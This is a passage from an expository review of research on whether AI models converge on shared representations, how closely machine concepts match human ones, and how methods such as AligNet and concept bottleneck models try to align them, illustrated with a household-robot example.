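The other reason is depth. Each layer of a network has its own representation, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 scores, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. Even if every score were due to chance, the best match would usually be higher for the deeper pair because it is picked from more scores.

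Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired the pictures with the wrong captions, searched all the layers again for the best match, and repeated this many times. Their threshold is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold.

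They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the image models, but did not match them more closely on how far apart those neighbours were. Comparisons between video and language models gave similar results when the video models were large enough.

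The researchers therefore proposed the weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is compatible with the Platonic version, since networks with the same overall layout must also have the same neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the results weaken the case for global convergence but don't refute it.

### How local is a neighbourhood?

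Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which may not be very near. If a collection contains only two cars, any reasonable model will make them neighbours. In a larger collection, two models can make sensible but different choices. An image model might match a photo of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photo's caption with one about the same make of car.

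In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still agree on an item's nearest neighbours when the collection is larger. For one image model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, which would be less than one in a million, but the models share hardly any of their closest neighbours. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size can't fully explain the drop. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between image and language models stayed stable as the collection grew.

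Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the language models may have had too little information. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved as captions got longer, but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA between image and language models had reached 83–92% of its value between two image models. A stricter measure, which compares the rank order of all the distances, had reached only 51–58% of its value between two image models.

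They concluded that models of images and of text share broad categories but arrange the details differently. However, their results show that some of the detail is shared too. When they compared the order of distances only among pictures of the same category, agreement between image and text models reached 77–85% of the level between image models.

Researchers tested whether newer language models continued an earlier trend, in which more capable language models agreed more with image models. Agreement levelled off when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge. It kept rising, though less predictably, when they used tests of text prediction and common sense.

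### Relations or distances?

CKA compares whole layouts and depends on the size of each similarity, while neighbour overlap compares only which items are nearby and doesn't use exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two differences.

They needed a measure that covers the whole layout but ignores exact distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. The trees for networks A and B have five links each. A's tree runs from the wine glass to the cup, the casserole, the dumbbell, the ball and the tub. B's tree shares three of these links, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

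Across the same 204 pairs of models, spanning-tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, even after calibration, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.968. You et al. then gave each shared link or neighbour less credit if its distance differed between the two models. On their moderate setting, a 10% difference leaves almost no credit, and average agreement fell to about 6% of its original level. Such a strict rule is bound to lower agreement somewhat, but the trend with capability also weakened, which is more informative. They concluded that relations between items converge across the whole layout, while distances converge much less.

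### What do the studies disagree about?

Shi and colleagues argue that these conclusions differ largely because the researchers used different criteria. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. Two models with the same distances also have the same order of distances, and models with the same order have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. The reverse is not true, as A and B show. Two models can also have the same neighbours but different trees, or the same tree but different neighbours. The criteria therefore form a branching order, which mathematicians call a lattice.

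Under the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, the criteria two models meet describe what the models share, so we can't tell from any single score whether they have converged. The table shows how this applies to the four earlier studies.

| Study | What it measured | Its conclusion | Objection from Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Mainly neighbour overlap | Models converge on one model of reality | This implies agreement on all distances, but neighbour overlap is a weak criterion |
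| Gröger and colleagues | CKA, neighbour overlap and other scores, corrected for chance | Only local neighbourhoods clearly converge | The correction itself can remove the trend in CKA |
| Koepke and colleagues | Neighbour overlap with up to 15 million items | Models share only coarse structure | In a larger collection, ten neighbours cover a shorter distance, which explains at least part of the fall |
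| You and colleagues | Spanning-tree overlap, with and without distances | Relations converge globally too | About 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour |

The objection about spanning trees also applies to A and B, since all three links they share are between nearest neighbours. Other kinds of links matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not show that they matched more often in larger models. So there is little independent evidence that relations converge across the whole layout.

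The two groups disagree less about the size of the collection. Koepke and colleagues had pointed out that ten neighbours become a finer test as the collection grows, and both groups found that agreement is stable when the number of neighbours grows with the collection. For the same 1,024 items, Gröger and colleagues call agreement on the nearest 1% "local", while Koepke and colleagues call it "coarse".

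The real disagreement is over whether the overall layout converges, and it depends on the correction for chance. The layers with the highest chance scores tend to set the threshold, even if the best real match came from other layers. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.45 against a threshold of 0.25. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the larger model now appears less similar.

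Shi and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real models. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between CKA and model size was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after. In the Pythia family it hardly changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families they studied. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

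That seems right, although their evidence doesn't establish convergence either. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1 model, too few for a reliable trend. The results also depended on how they prepared the data. In one family, leaving out a step that limits extreme values reversed the middle-layer trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap. The safest conclusion is that capable image and language models agree on broad groupings well above chance, but don't agree on the closest neighbours in a large collection. Nobody has shown that their overall layouts are becoming the same.

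### Can models agree internally but reason differently?

Even a high alignment score may reveal little about what models do with their representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, with two larger models as a check. The models were more alike on problems that few of them solved. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved, and neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. If models grow alike because they represent reality correctly, they should instead be most alike on problems they can solve.

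Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas a science question may allow several ways to reach the answer. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

The researchers also divided each model's layers into two stages at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models seemed to take in a problem in similar ways and then diverge as they produced an answer.

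Another experiment looked for information shared across models about whether an answer was correct. A classifier trained on one model's internal states predicted another model's success 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 63% it would get by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information it relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the test. The models therefore made little use of this information, although they may not have contained much of it.

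In this experiment, training made the models less alike. Average CKA was 0.864 for untrained networks and 0.612 for trained ones, and neighbour overlap was 0.592 for untrained networks and 0.435 for trained ones. Because untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, their similarity can come only from their common design and from receiving the same text.

These figures need some caution because Usama and Chang reported uncalibrated CKA, which network width can inflate. The scores also varied greatly from layer to layer, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. But neighbour overlap, which is much less sensitive to width, supports both main comparisons. A high score therefore needs to be compared with a shuffled baseline, which shows how similar two networks would look if their items were unrelated, and an untrained baseline, which shows how similar they look before learning anything.

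### Does agreement between models mean agreement with people?

Two models may agree because of something they share with each other but not with people. Suppose two household robots both learn "fragile" from the owner's eight labels, and both prefer the rule "glass". They will agree about all sixteen objects in the house but disagree with the owner about eight of them. The second robot adds no evidence about what she means by "fragile", because it has the same examples and the same inductive bias as the first.

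Many large models learn from overlapping collections of text and pictures, and most language models use a design called the transformer. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compared systems that predict how a simulated scene will change, each built on a different image model. Those built on transformers became more like a reference model during training, while one built on a ResNet, an older design, did not. The reference model was also a transformer, so the transformer-based systems may have been converging on a feature of the design rather than of the world.

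Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models differ in design and training data. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven independently trained models that predict how atoms interact. All seven organised the chemical elements in the same periodic pattern, regardless of their architecture or training data. The natural abstraction hypothesis would predict this result, but chemistry is a favourable case because the periodic pattern comes from physics. Agreement is less assured for a concept such as "fragile", whose boundary depends partly on what people mind breaking.

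Text written by people reflects many of the distinctions people make, so language models that converge may be converging partly on human concepts. Huh and colleagues found that the similarities between colours in language models resembled those people perceive. They had to compare the models with human data to learn this, because the models' agreement with one another would not have shown it.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment scores can't determine what a representation is about. Two networks might have perfectly matching states that activate for dogs and also for horses in poor light. Whether the horses count as errors depends on what the rest of the system uses the state for, as with the robot's internal number that rises for thin objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that different systems develop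 similar structures, but finds no good reason to conclude that they are converging on a Platonic reality.

Two networks can also categorise objects differently even when every object has the same nearest neighbour in both. If networks A and B both classify anything within 12 units of the wine glass as fragile, A will include the casserole and the dumbbell, and B will include the ball and the tub, so they will make different mistakes.

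Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two robots classify the porcelain cup differently, at least one of them must disagree with the owner, so she knows the cup is worth asking about. If both say it is sturdy, she can't tell whether they are right without giving her own answer.

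## How closely do machine concepts match people's, and how closely do people match each other?

Researchers also compare machines' concepts with people's directly, which is hard because people don't entirely agree with one another. For example, a robot's concept of a cup may differ from its owner's but match her neighbour's.

### How many concepts of a finch are there?

For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare either animals or politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question was asked twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't just guessing.

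The researchers then grouped people who answered alike and treated each group as holding one version of the concept. Their statistical method uses few groups but adds more when people's answers differ by more than ordinary inconsistency would explain. If there were only two people to sort, each question they agreed on would multiply the odds that they belong together by about 1.76 under the paper's settings, and each disagreement would multiply them by about 0.24. The two people would probably share a concept if they agreed on at least 26 of the 36 questions.

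The method found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept among up to 100 people per word. A formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed put the number of versions in the wider population at up to about 50 for some words. The chance that two random people share a version was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians, depending on the word.

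A second experiment produced similar totals with a different method. A thousand people said whether adjectives such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

People were largely unaware of this variety. In the first experiment, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. For most questions they guessed about two-thirds, whatever the true figure. Even people whose answer was almost unique usually thought they were in the majority. A robot's owner is therefore unlikely to know that her idea of "fragile" is unusual, and won't think to explain it.

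The study asked how finches relate to other animals. Two people could differ about that while sorting every bird in the same way, so the study doesn't show that people disagree about which birds are finches. The method also assumes that everyone is equally consistent, so careless participants could add to the number of groups. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50% and fell as low as 33% for some words. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement, because if a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below a half. The estimates of how often people share a version of a concept are safer to rely on.

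Marti and colleagues cite William Labov, who found in 1973 that people put the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagreed most about unusual shapes. The languages in the World Color Survey also divide the same colours with different numbers of words and different boundaries, so a robot that names colours as English speakers do will not match everyone.

### The noise ceiling

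Since people disagree, no machine can match all of them. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model can be expected to reach given this disagreement. Suppose ten people see a wine glass, a porcelain cup and an iron casserole, and choose the odd one out. Seven choose the casserole, two choose the glass because it is transparent, and one chooses the cup. The best a machine can do is choose the casserole, which matches 70% of them.

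Two random people from such a population would agree only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A machine at the ceiling would agree with people more often than they agree with one another. It would still be wrong for an owner who chose the glass, because it has learned the majority's answer rather than hers.

Many comparisons between people and machines use this odd-one-out task. The main dataset, THINGS, covers 1,854 objects and contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The third object provides context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine. Random guessing is right a third of the time, and the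 noise ceiling, the best accuracy possible given how much people's answers vary, is about 67%.

Language models can come close to that ceiling without seeing the pictures. In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B a description of each object and had it supply the word. They used the model's internal state just before the word as its representation of the concept, and predicted that people would reject whichever object was least like the other two. This matched 63.2% of people's choices, against a ceiling of 67.7%, or 87% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, matched 48.1%. A later version of the study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), found that the model differed from people's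 judgements on dimensions that depend on how things look.

### Broad categories and typical members

A high odd-one-out score is weak evidence of the ability to make fine distinctions, such as picking the odd one out of three birds, because three random objects rarely have much in common. If the objects were spread evenly over 27 categories, all three would come from the same category only about once in 729 triplets.

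In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues compared the internal representations of more than 40 language models with people's judgements of how well items fit categories. People consider an orange a typical fruit, for example, and a squash a much less typical one. The judgements came from three classic studies from the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

To test the categories, they used the k-means algorithm to sort each model's representations into as many clusters as people had categories. They scored the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer, which represents a word before the model uses any context, and about 0.55 at whichever layer matched people best. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, scored 0.60.

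Broad agreement is fairly clearly above chance, but its size is uncertain. Choosing each model's best layer after seeing the results raises the scores. The paper's detailed results for the input layer are also much lower than the average given in its text. In the detailed results, BERT-large scores between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three datasets, and most other models score below 0.15.

To test typicality, the researchers measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2. BERT-large reached 0.38 on one of the three datasets, while Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method, reached between 0.35 and 0.44 on all of them. A model may therefore group robins and penguins with other birds without representing robins as the better example. The same pattern held for Spanish, German, Italian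 and Russian translations of the items.

For a household robot, this would mean knowing that wine glasses and thick jars are both glassware, but not knowing which one people think of first when someone says "glass".

### Do language models compress more than people?

*From Tokens to Thoughts* also makes a bolder claim, that language models compress their concepts aggressively while people keep "inefficient" ones that preserve more meaning. It scores a set of categories by

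L = I(*X*; *C*) + β × *D*

where I(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is, and *D* is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. Lower scores are better, and the researchers set β to 1. At every number of clusters they tried, the models' clusters scored better than the human categories.

The test favours the models, however, because it measures distances in the model's own space. K-means chooses its clusters to make *D* small in that space, which people never saw. Suppose a robot places four objects on a line, mostly by whether they are glass, with the wine glass at 0, the glass paperweight at 1, the porcelain cup at 4 and the iron casserole at 5. Its owner cares mostly about fragility, so in her space the cup is at 1 and the paperweight is at 4.

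| Groups | Complexity | L in the robot's space | L in the owner's space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass and paperweight; cup and casserole | 1 bit | 1.25 | 5 |
| Wine glass and cup; paperweight and casserole | 1 bit | 5 | 1.25 |

The robot's groups score better than the owner's in the robot's space and worse in hers, although neither the robot nor the owner compresses more than the other. A fair test would also score both sets of categories in a space built from people's similarity judgements. At least one earlier version of the paper used only input-layer representations. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds the deeper layers but keeps the one-sided comparison. That comparison shows that people's categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's space, so people and models organise items differently, but it doesn't show that models compress more than people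 do.

The colour-naming experiment by Imel and Zaslavsky is better evidence for that claim, because three of its four models settled on simpler vocabularies than human languages use. However, it covered only one kind of concept. It is also unclear whether a better score on L is of much use, since the score had no significant correlation with performance on a general knowledge test among 13 models that Shani and colleagues tested.

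### What do people and machines pay attention to?

Some studies try to identify the properties behind the judgements. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and as many from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw photographs. They then used an algorithm to give each object a weight of zero or more on each of several dimensions, fitting the weights to predict the answers. Two objects are similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. If a tomato has 2 for "food" and 1 for "red", and milk has 2 for "food" and 1 for "white", their similarity is 2 × 2 = 4.

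The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 that earlier work had found in people's answers. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had dimensions for white, red, black, tubular and spherical things, while the models had extra ones for vegetables, headwear and livestock. The human list, which *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reproduces, also includes "thin or flat", the property the robot's owner has in mind.

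The study's dimensions correctly predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's answers, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's. Each figure measures how well the dimensions summarise that group's own answers, not how often the models agreed with people. The researchers chose a label for each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights, so two dimensions can both fit the label "animal-related" and still cover different things.

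In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the internal representations of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, to work out its odd-one-out choices for 20 million triplets. These choices gave 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 for people. The network's overall arrangement of objects had a correlation of 0.55 with people's, and the best-matched pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.80. But on the dimension closest to people's "animal-related" one, the network gave some animals very low weights and gave high weights to cages and mesh.

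Two experts then rated each dimension without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the dimensions from people described what kind of thing an object is, such as food. The network's dimensions more often described appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed appearance with kind. Four other networks also leaned towards appearance, although Mahner and colleagues found a smaller bias in CLIP, which learned from pictures and text together. Training on human similarity judgements can also bring networks closer to people.

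The network and people often chose the same object for different reasons. For example, a robot and its owner might both pick the casserole over the wine glass and the cup, the owner because it is the sturdy one and the robot because it is the dark one. If the casserole were white, they would choose differently.

The study also has limits. Both experts belonged to the laboratory that ran it, and VGG-16 is a very old network. People may also rely more on appearance when they recognise something at a glance than when they take their time comparing three objects.

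Models trained mostly on text seem to have the opposite problem. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 represented 4,442 words. The models matched people well on aspects such as emotion, but less well on sensation and movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the improvement was associated with its training on images. This fits Fisher's view that a language model's concept of lavender is missing something, but it also suggests that designers can supply part of it.

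### Do better models resemble the brain more?

Brain scans let researchers compare models with people without relying on what people say. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow. The scans came from four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received a caption for each. The researchers used CKA to compare the layout of the photographs inside each model with their layout in 180 brain regions.

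Models that did better on standard tests also tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. These correlations don't measure how closely any model matches the brain. If three models scored 50, 60 and 70 on a test, and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on brain match, the correlation would be 1 even though none of them matched the brain closely.

The match also appeared early. Vision models reached about 85% of their highest score after a fifth of their training, while their accuracy rose more slowly. Shen and colleagues first suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards high performance. The ICML 2026 version, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, more cautiously describes them as an early correlate of learning. The caution seems right, because a model could learn broad categories first, which might improve both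 its match with the brain and its later performance. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, a language model likewise gained most of its agreement with human categories early in training.

Four people are a small sample, though the results were nearly identical for all of them. A more basic limit is that they only looked at pictures, so according to the ICML version, the language-model results concern the meaning of what people saw, not how the brain processes language. Network width may also have inflated the CKA scores, although this matters less with so many photographs.

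### Why do the studies disagree?

A model can look more or less human-like depending on how researchers test it. Du and colleagues showed this with 48 objects. When they asked the vision-language model Qwen2-VL odd-one-out questions, the similarities implied by its answers correlated at 0.70 with people's. When they calculated similarities from its internal representations instead, the correlation was 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the two methods gave correlations of 0.51 and 0.49, respectively.

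A likely reason is that a model's representation of a cup includes much that doesn't matter to a particular question, perhaps including the word's spelling. A simple distance between representations counts all of it, while the model's answer can draw on only the relevant parts. This may partly explain the weak results for typicality, which rest on the distance between two words. The strong result for Llama 3 came from a setup that gave the model a full description of each object and dozens of worked examples, which helped it use the relevant information.

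Answers can also overstate how closely a model's concepts match people's. A model may repeat what people have written about an object without being able to apply the concept, like the models that defined concepts correctly but misjudged examples. And as with two networks, a model and a person's brain can arrange pictures similarly even when the model and the person disagree about which objects count as "fragile".

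### What about the models of 2026?

All these large comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. Studies that need internal representations also can't include models such as Claude and GPT-5, because their developers don't release those representations. For the strongest models, outside researchers must rely mostly on the models' answers.

The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini took clinical vision tests. The models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at tasks that seem much simpler, such as comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines. A robot with the same weakness could name the porcelain cup and still misjudge how thin its sides are.

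A small test posted on a forum, *Claude and ChatGPT vs. a human annotator on "show, don't tell" features*, gave four AI models and one person the same definition of a literary device called "materialized metaphor" and asked them to find it in 100 scenes. The person found it in 9, Grok in none, Gemini in about 2, ChatGPT 5.5 in 40 and Claude Fable 5 in 78. No model's choice of scenes matched the person's much better than chance. One annotator is a poor standard, because a second reader might well have marked different scenes. But the models also differed widely from one another, so the definition did not give them a shared concept.

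## Can a machine be trained to use human concepts?

If a machine groups things differently from people, its designers can try to correct this with training. One method uses people's judgements of similarity to rearrange a neural network's internal representations. Another makes the network describe each case using concepts people have named, and base its answer on that description.

### Changing what a network treats as similar

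Given pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Lampinen and Greff (2025) report in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture.

The human odd-one-out answers in THINGS cover fewer than two thousand pictures, so a large network trained directly on them soon overfits to those pictures and forgets much of what it could do before. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, got around this with a method called AligNet, which Nature published in November 2025. It has three steps:

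1. The researchers took a strong vision model, SigLIP-So400m, and left it unchanged, but trained a small adapter to adjust its representations so that they predicted people's choices in THINGS. The model and adapter together are the "teacher".
2. The teacher answered 10 million new odd-one-out questions about pictures from ImageNet.
3. The researchers trained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's answers.

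The adapter makes an affine change to the 1,152 numbers that represent each picture. This can make some differences count for more, such as whether something is alive, and others for less, such as the colour of the background. For pictures *i*, *j* and *k*, the teacher's probability that *i* and *j* are the most similar pair, and so that *k* is the odd one out, is

P(*k* is the odd one out) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ))

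where *S* is the similarity between two pictures. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a wine glass and a porcelain cup, 1 for the cup and an iron casserole, and 0 for the glass and the casserole. The teacher then gives the casserole a 67% chance of being the odd one out, the glass 24% and the cup 9%. This is close to the choices of the ten people in the earlier example, who split seven, two and one.

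Muttenthaler and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate splits like this from the THINGS data, then trained the adapter to match them rather than just the most popular answer. The adapter raised the original model's agreement with people's choices from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

The researchers sorted the ImageNet pictures into clusters and, for each set of three, drew two from one cluster and one from another instead of choosing all three at random. With so many varied pictures, they could retrain each entire student without overfitting. A penalty kept the students from changing more than necessary.

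### Did the students become more human-like?

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student models on new human judgements, using a dataset called Levels that they collected from 473 people. Its coarse questions compare things from very different categories, its fine questions compare things within a category, and its boundary questions show two things from one category and one from another. The table gives the range of scores across the models.

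| Kind of question | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The biggest gains were on coarse questions, where the weakest model had started barely above the 33% it would get by guessing.

The students scored higher than the rate of agreement among people because the two scores measure different things. Suppose four out of five people choose the starfish and one chooses the cat. The human score compares each person with the majority of the others, so four of the five match and the score is 80%. A model that chooses the starfish matches the majority and scores 100%. A student can therefore outscore a typical person by learning the most common answers. But even the best student missed the majority's answer to nearly a third of the coarse questions.

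The student models' uncertainty also corresponded more closely to how hard people found the questions. On coarse questions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The new arrangement helped with other tasks too. Before training, one classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it placed them near other animals, which helps if someone uses a single picture of a lizard to show it what an animal is. In tests where models had to learn each category from one labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pet breeds. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that models tend to get wrong.

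This could help a household robot that has only a few labels from its owner. If it represents the porcelain cup as more like the wine glass than like the casserole, it is more likely to extend "fragile" to the cup. The robot would still need to learn from her where "fragile" stops applying, because similarity doesn't determine that. The students also learned a single set of similarities for every purpose, although the cup belongs with the glass when she is packing and perhaps with the casserole when she is serving soup. Those similarities reflect people's typical judgements, which may differ from hers.

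### Making the machine answer through named concepts

AligNet changes a network's representations but gives the owner nothing to read or correct. A concept bottleneck model does. As *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out, it has two parts:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The first part, *g*, turns an input *x*, such as a photograph, into a list of values *ĉ*, one for each named concept. The second part, *f*, uses only those values to produce the answer *ŷ*. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer.

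Suppose the robot has one unit for "thin" and one for "glass", each with a value between 0 and 1, and pads an object for moving if

3 × thin + glass − 2

is above zero. It sees the porcelain cup from a bad angle and gives it 0.2 for "thin" and 0 for "glass". The total is −1.4, so it doesn't pad the cup. The owner can see which value is wrong and change "thin" to 1. The total becomes 1, and the robot pads the cup without any retraining.

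The bottleneck doesn't remove the problem of underdetermination, because the robot also has to learn "thin" from examples, which strangers may have labelled.

### When a "colour" unit also carries shape

A unit can also carry information that its name doesn't mention, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the robot has to put cups on one shelf and bowls on another, but its designers have given it units only for "red" and "blue". Half the cups and half the bowls are red and the rest are blue, so knowing the colour should leave the robot guessing. After training, its units have these values:

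| Object | "Red" | "Blue" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Red bowl | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Blue cup | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Blue bowl | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If a value above 0.5 counts as "yes", a designer who checked both units against the colour labels would find them 100% accurate. But both values are 0.1 higher for a cup than for a bowl of the same colour, so the robot can sort the dishes perfectly by adding the two values. Its explanation would mention only colour, although it is using shape.

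Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the owner sees 0.8 for "red" on the red bowl and corrects it to 1, the sum rises to 1.1 and the robot puts the bowl with the cups. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists both leakage and unpredictable effects of corrections among the five main limitations of models trained on concept labels.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, which it defines as a unit carrying more information about the answer than the true concept does. Here the true colours give 0 bits of information about shape, while the two units together give 1 bit. A unit can also leak information about another concept on the list.

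One test compares how well a simple classifier predicts the answer from the true concept labels and from the units' values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a version of this test. In one of its examples, a "young" unit encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify a person as male. Another test, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), shuffles the concept information to make it meaningless. A model that used the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. One popular design, which gets its concept labels from another AI model instead of from people, failed this test badly.

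A low leakage score can be misleading, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more information about the answer their predicted concepts contained than the true concepts did. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and an energy-based model scored 0.002. But the energy-based model predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would have done little to improve its answers.

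Designers can reduce leakage by rounding each value to 0 or 1 before the model uses it, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example, the two values would then always add up to 1, and the robot would have to guess again because the list has no concept for shape. To make up for missing concepts, some designers add unnamed units that can carry any information. This restores accuracy, but the owner can no longer read everything the answer depends on.

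### When can a machine's variable take a human name?

Since accurate labels aren't enough, designers need another standard for deciding whether a unit's name is justified. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, base theirs on whether the machine can communicate with a particular person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", for example, but it would mean nothing to most patients.

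They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one of her concepts, such as the colour or size of an object. She turns one knob at a time and watches the machine's variables. If she can tell which variable goes with which knob, she can transfer the concept's name to that variable. In the simplest case, where she can change each concept separately, this requires

*M* = μ(*G*, *N*)

where *M* is the machine's variable, *G* is one human concept, *N* is independent random noise and μ is the rule that connects them. There are two conditions:

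- While *G* stays fixed, *M* must not respond to changes in any other concept.
- As *G* increases, the average value of *M* must always rise or always fall.

The robot's "red" unit breaks the first condition, because swapping a red bowl for a red cup changes its value from 0.8 to 0.9. The variable *u* in the vase example also breaks it, because *u* combines height with darkness.

Researchers call a representation disentangled if it meets the first condition, and many have hoped that this would make it understandable. The second condition shows why it might not. Suppose the robot has two variables that depend only on how thick an object's walls are:

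| Wall thickness | Variable A | Variable B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 10 | 3 |
| 2 mm | 20 | 1 |
| 3 mm | 30 | 4 |
| 4 mm | 40 | 2 |

Both variables are disentangled, but the owner could use the word "thickness" only for A. B goes down, up and down again as the walls get thicker, so she couldn't predict how it would change next. A method that separated every factor perfectly could still produce variables like B.

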